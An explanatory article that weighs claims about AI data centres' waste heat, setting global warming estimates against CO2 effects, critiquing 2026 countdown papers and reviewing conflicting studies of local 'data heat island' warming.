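The gap between warming from CO2 and warming from waste heat grows over time. Running 1 TW of data centres on gas for 25 years warms the planet by about 0.04°C through CO2 and 0.003°C through waste heat. After a century, the warming from CO2 would be about 0.16°C, while the warming from waste heat would still be 0.003°C.

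A nuclear plant releases more heat than a gas plant per unit of electricity, but switching from gas to nuclear would still avoid more than 90% of the warming over 25 years, and a larger share after that.

### The old argument about a hot planet

Scientists worried about waste heat before most of them worried about CO2. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat it released would rival the heat Earth receives from the sun within 200 years.

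In 1975, the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner estimated a much earlier date. He thought people should not let waste heat warm the Earth by more than 1°C. Energy use in Western economies was growing by 7% a year, and at that rate the world would reach his limit in about 2050.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*, repeated his calculation with newer data, in which the world's energy use grew by only 2 to 2.6% a year. They also allowed 12°C of warming, at which heat stress could make much of the planet uninhabitable for people and other mammals. They estimated that waste heat would cause that much warming between 2290 and 2370.

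Chaisson set the limit at 3°C of warming. Balbi and Lingam used 6°C, which might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and 42°C, at which the Earth could start losing its water to space. The last column below uses the same growth rate for every limit, starting from today's 20 TW.

| Source | Warming allowed | Heat needed | Growth a year | When the limit arrives | At 2% a year from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
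| Von Hoerner | 1°C | 2,100 TW | 7% | about 2050 | 235 years |
| Chaisson | 3°C | 4,800 TW | 2% | in about 280 years | 280 years |
| Balbi and Lingam | 6°C | 10,400 TW | 1% | roughly 1,000 years after industrial growth began | 315 years |
| Mullan and Haqq-Misra | 12°C | 22,000 TW | 2–2.6% | 2290–2370 | 355 years |
| Balbi and Lingam | 42°C | 88,000 TW | 1% | roughly 1,000 years after industrial growth began | 425 years |

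The heat needed rises 42-fold from the first row to the last, but the time to reach it less than doubles, because energy use that grows by 2% a year doubles every 35 years. The growth rate matters far more. At 7% a year, the world would reach von Hoerner's limit in less than 70 years, and at 1% in more than 460.

None of these calculations includes the feedbacks that amplify warming, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. If the feedbacks are included using the IPCC's central estimate, 1°C of warming takes about 660 TW instead of von Hoerner's 2,100 TW, and 3°C takes about 2,000 TW instead of Chaisson's 4,800 TW. That would bring Chaisson's date forward by about 45 years.

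Feedbacks also explain why estimates of the present effect differ. In *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) calculated that direct heat had warmed the planet by 0.012°C in 2017. With feedbacks, the same heat would eventually cause nearly 0.03°C of warming.

Hein and Rudelle also considered how much the economy could grow before the planet became too hot. Since 1960, energy use has grown more slowly than output, and if that relationship holds, 2% annual economic growth would raise energy use by about 1.35% a year. They set a limit of 7°C of total warming, with greenhouse gases causing 2 to 5°C of it. Even with massive use of fusion power, economic growth would push warming to that limit within a few centuries.

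The physics behind these warnings is sound, but the assumption that growth will continue for centuries is much less certain. Von Hoerner's paper also gave 2026 as the date when the human population would grow without limit, but population growth has slowed instead. Mullan and Haqq-Misra plotted one path on which energy use levels off at 63 TW and waste heat never becomes important.

### The 6.5-year countdown

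William Zhu and Lei Zhu applied the argument to AI in their first paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026). They argue that the growth of computing will reach the limit of the Earth's ability to shed heat. They correctly treat nuclear and fossil power as sources of new heat, and solar and wind power as safe, but they give no growth rate for AI.

Their second paper calculates the countdown to 1.5°C of warming, which they treat as the point that could trigger an irreversible ecological collapse. They assume that the world is 0.3°C away from it. They estimate that warming the climate system by 1°C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so 0.3°C takes 1.42 × 10²³. The Earth now absorbs more energy than it radiates, which adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the remaining 0.3°C would take 6.5 years.

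That calculation doesn't include AI. The Zhus hold the imbalance constant and acknowledge that it exists mainly because greenhouse gases trap heat. All the energy people use equals about 3% of the imbalance, and the electricity data centres use equals less than 0.01%.

AI's heat would hardly change the date. If AI-focused data centres drew 25 GW in 2026 and their power use grew by 50% a year, their heat over 6.5 years would bring the date forward by about ten hours. If nuclear plants supplied all the power, the plants' own waste heat would raise that to a little over a day.

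The Zhus also describe a runaway scenario in which AI's heat could shorten the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to release an average of about 210 to 440 TW over that time, 10 to 20 times all the energy people now use. They mention power supply and factories as limits on AI's growth, but don't check whether the scenario fits within them.

The countdown also overestimates the rate of ordinary warming. Warming of 0.3°C in 6.5 years would be 0.46°C per decade, well above the 0.27°C that Forster and colleagues measured. At the measured rate, 0.3°C would take about 11 years. But the world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, so greenhouse gases could push it past 1.5°C in about four years. That is not a threshold at which the whole climate system collapses.

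### The 67-year limit

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, do use a growth rate. Robert Nachtrieb works at MIT Sloan, and Steven Smith at the rocket company Blue Origin. They calculate when waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to 100°C, the boiling point of water:

years = 10 ÷ growth rate

The 10 is the natural logarithm of about 22,000, the factor by which energy use would have to grow. At 15% a year, energy use would reach the limit in 67 years.

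The 15% is roughly how fast data centres' electricity demand has grown over the past five years. But Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the world's energy, including petrol for cars and coal for steelworks, and data centres' electricity is less than 0.3% of that. Here is what happens at other rates, assuming that all the added energy is new heat:

| What grows | Growth a year | Years until 0.1°C of added warming | Years until 100°C |
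|---|---|---|---|
| All the world's energy, at data centres' rate | 15% | 10 | 67 |
| Data centres alone | 15% | 47 | 106 |
| All the world's energy, at electricity's recent rate | 2.9% | 50 | 350 |
| All the world's energy, at its average rate since 1964 | 2.1% | 68 | 470 |

The 0.1°C column includes feedbacks, but the 100°C column uses Nachtrieb and Smith's method, which leaves out even the ordinary greenhouse effect. Including it would cut the 67 years to about 62.

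Growing at 15% a year for 47 years would take data centres from 55 GW to about 66 TW, or 18 times the electricity the world now generates. The 100°C limit is even further from anything people could build, because data centres would have to release two and a half times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The planet would have become too hot to live on long before then.

Nachtrieb and Smith recognise that high energy prices, better efficiency or a shortage of training data could slow AI before then. They present their calculation as a lesson about exponential growth, and it works well as one, but it fails as a forecast of AI's effect on the climate because it assumes that the whole economy grows like data centres.

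### Do data centres heat their neighbourhoods?

Waste heat that is negligible for the planet can still warm the area around its source, as it already does in large cities. Chaisson cites measurements in Tokyo in which air conditioning made the streets about 2°C warmer.

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) reported in *The data heat island effect* that land around data centres warms by 2°C on average after they open. They used satellite measurements of land temperature from 2004 to 2024 on a 500-metre grid. They started with more than 11,000 data centres and excluded those in dense cities, where traffic and heating could distort the results. Removing faulty data left about 6,700 records.

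They removed the effect of the seasons, then compared each site's temperature with its own average over the five years before the data centre opened. Temperatures rose by 2.07°C on average, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1°C. A one-year or ten-year baseline gave almost the same result. Land up to 4.5 km away warmed by at least 1°C on average, and some warming reached 10 km. About 343 million people live within that distance.

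This is hard to believe because data centres release so little heat. If 11,000 data centres share the 55 GW that all data centres draw, each releases about 5 MW. Spread over a circle 4.5 km in radius, that is 0.08 watts per square metre, about a two-thousandth of the sunlight that the ground absorbs on average. Wind also carries much of the heat away. A gigawatt site would release 200 times as much, but very few sites are that large.

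Comparing each site only with its own past also doesn't show what caused the change. Replacing fields with roofs, roads and car parks warms the land whether or not the building contains servers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*, reports that independent researchers think this explains much of the effect. Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C* reports that Chris Preist of the University of Bristol similarly wants to know how much of the heat comes from computing and how much from sunlight falling on the building.

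Marinoni and colleagues found that temperatures jumped suddenly when the data centres opened. Builders clear the land a year or more before that, and servers usually fill a site gradually afterwards, so neither land clearing nor server heat should cause a jump in a single month.

They also point to places that warmed unusually fast, such as Aragon in Spain, where temperatures rose by about 2°C over 20 years. But Amazon opened its large data centres there only in 2022, so they can't have caused most of a 20-year trend.

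A later study looked for the same effect near Tokyo and found very little. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes how researchers used 13 years of satellite images to compare 12 data centres, built between 2011 and 2025, with control sites. They paid particular attention to nights, when sunlight doesn't mask the servers' heat. Across the whole cluster, the ground warmed by less than 0.3°C at night. By day it was 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler at the data centres, because their pale roofs reflected more sunlight than the farmland they had replaced.

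The researchers found that in drier climates, night-time warming began during construction, before any servers were running. They calculated that warming whole regions as much as the earlier study suggested would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the data centres could release.

This is better evidence about the cause, because it uses control sites and separates day from night. But it examines only 12 sites in detail, all in one area, and its lead author, Jiawei Jing, works for a development corporation, which may have an interest in the result. The calculation of the heat needed is easier to check and supports the same conclusion.

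Both studies measured ground and roof temperatures, which can differ a lot from the temperature of the air people feel. The Tokyo researchers think air within a few hundred metres of cooling vents can warm by up to 1°C in dry climates. A field study listed in Feedbagel's *Study Finds Data Center Development Correlated with Heat Island Effects* measured air temperatures directly and found that waste heat warmed nearby neighbourhoods by up to 2.2°C. In Slough, a town near London with a large cluster of data centres, researchers think residents can probably feel the heat from them, according to CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?*.

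People who live next to a large site therefore have reason to be concerned, especially during heatwaves. Planners could reduce the risk by measuring temperatures before and after construction, but Harper notes that no major data-centre market requires a temperature assessment before building starts.

Local heating would still make little difference to the global climate. Even if 6,700 data centres each warmed everything within 10 km by 1°C, they would affect about 0.4% of the Earth's surface and raise the global average temperature by 0.004°C.
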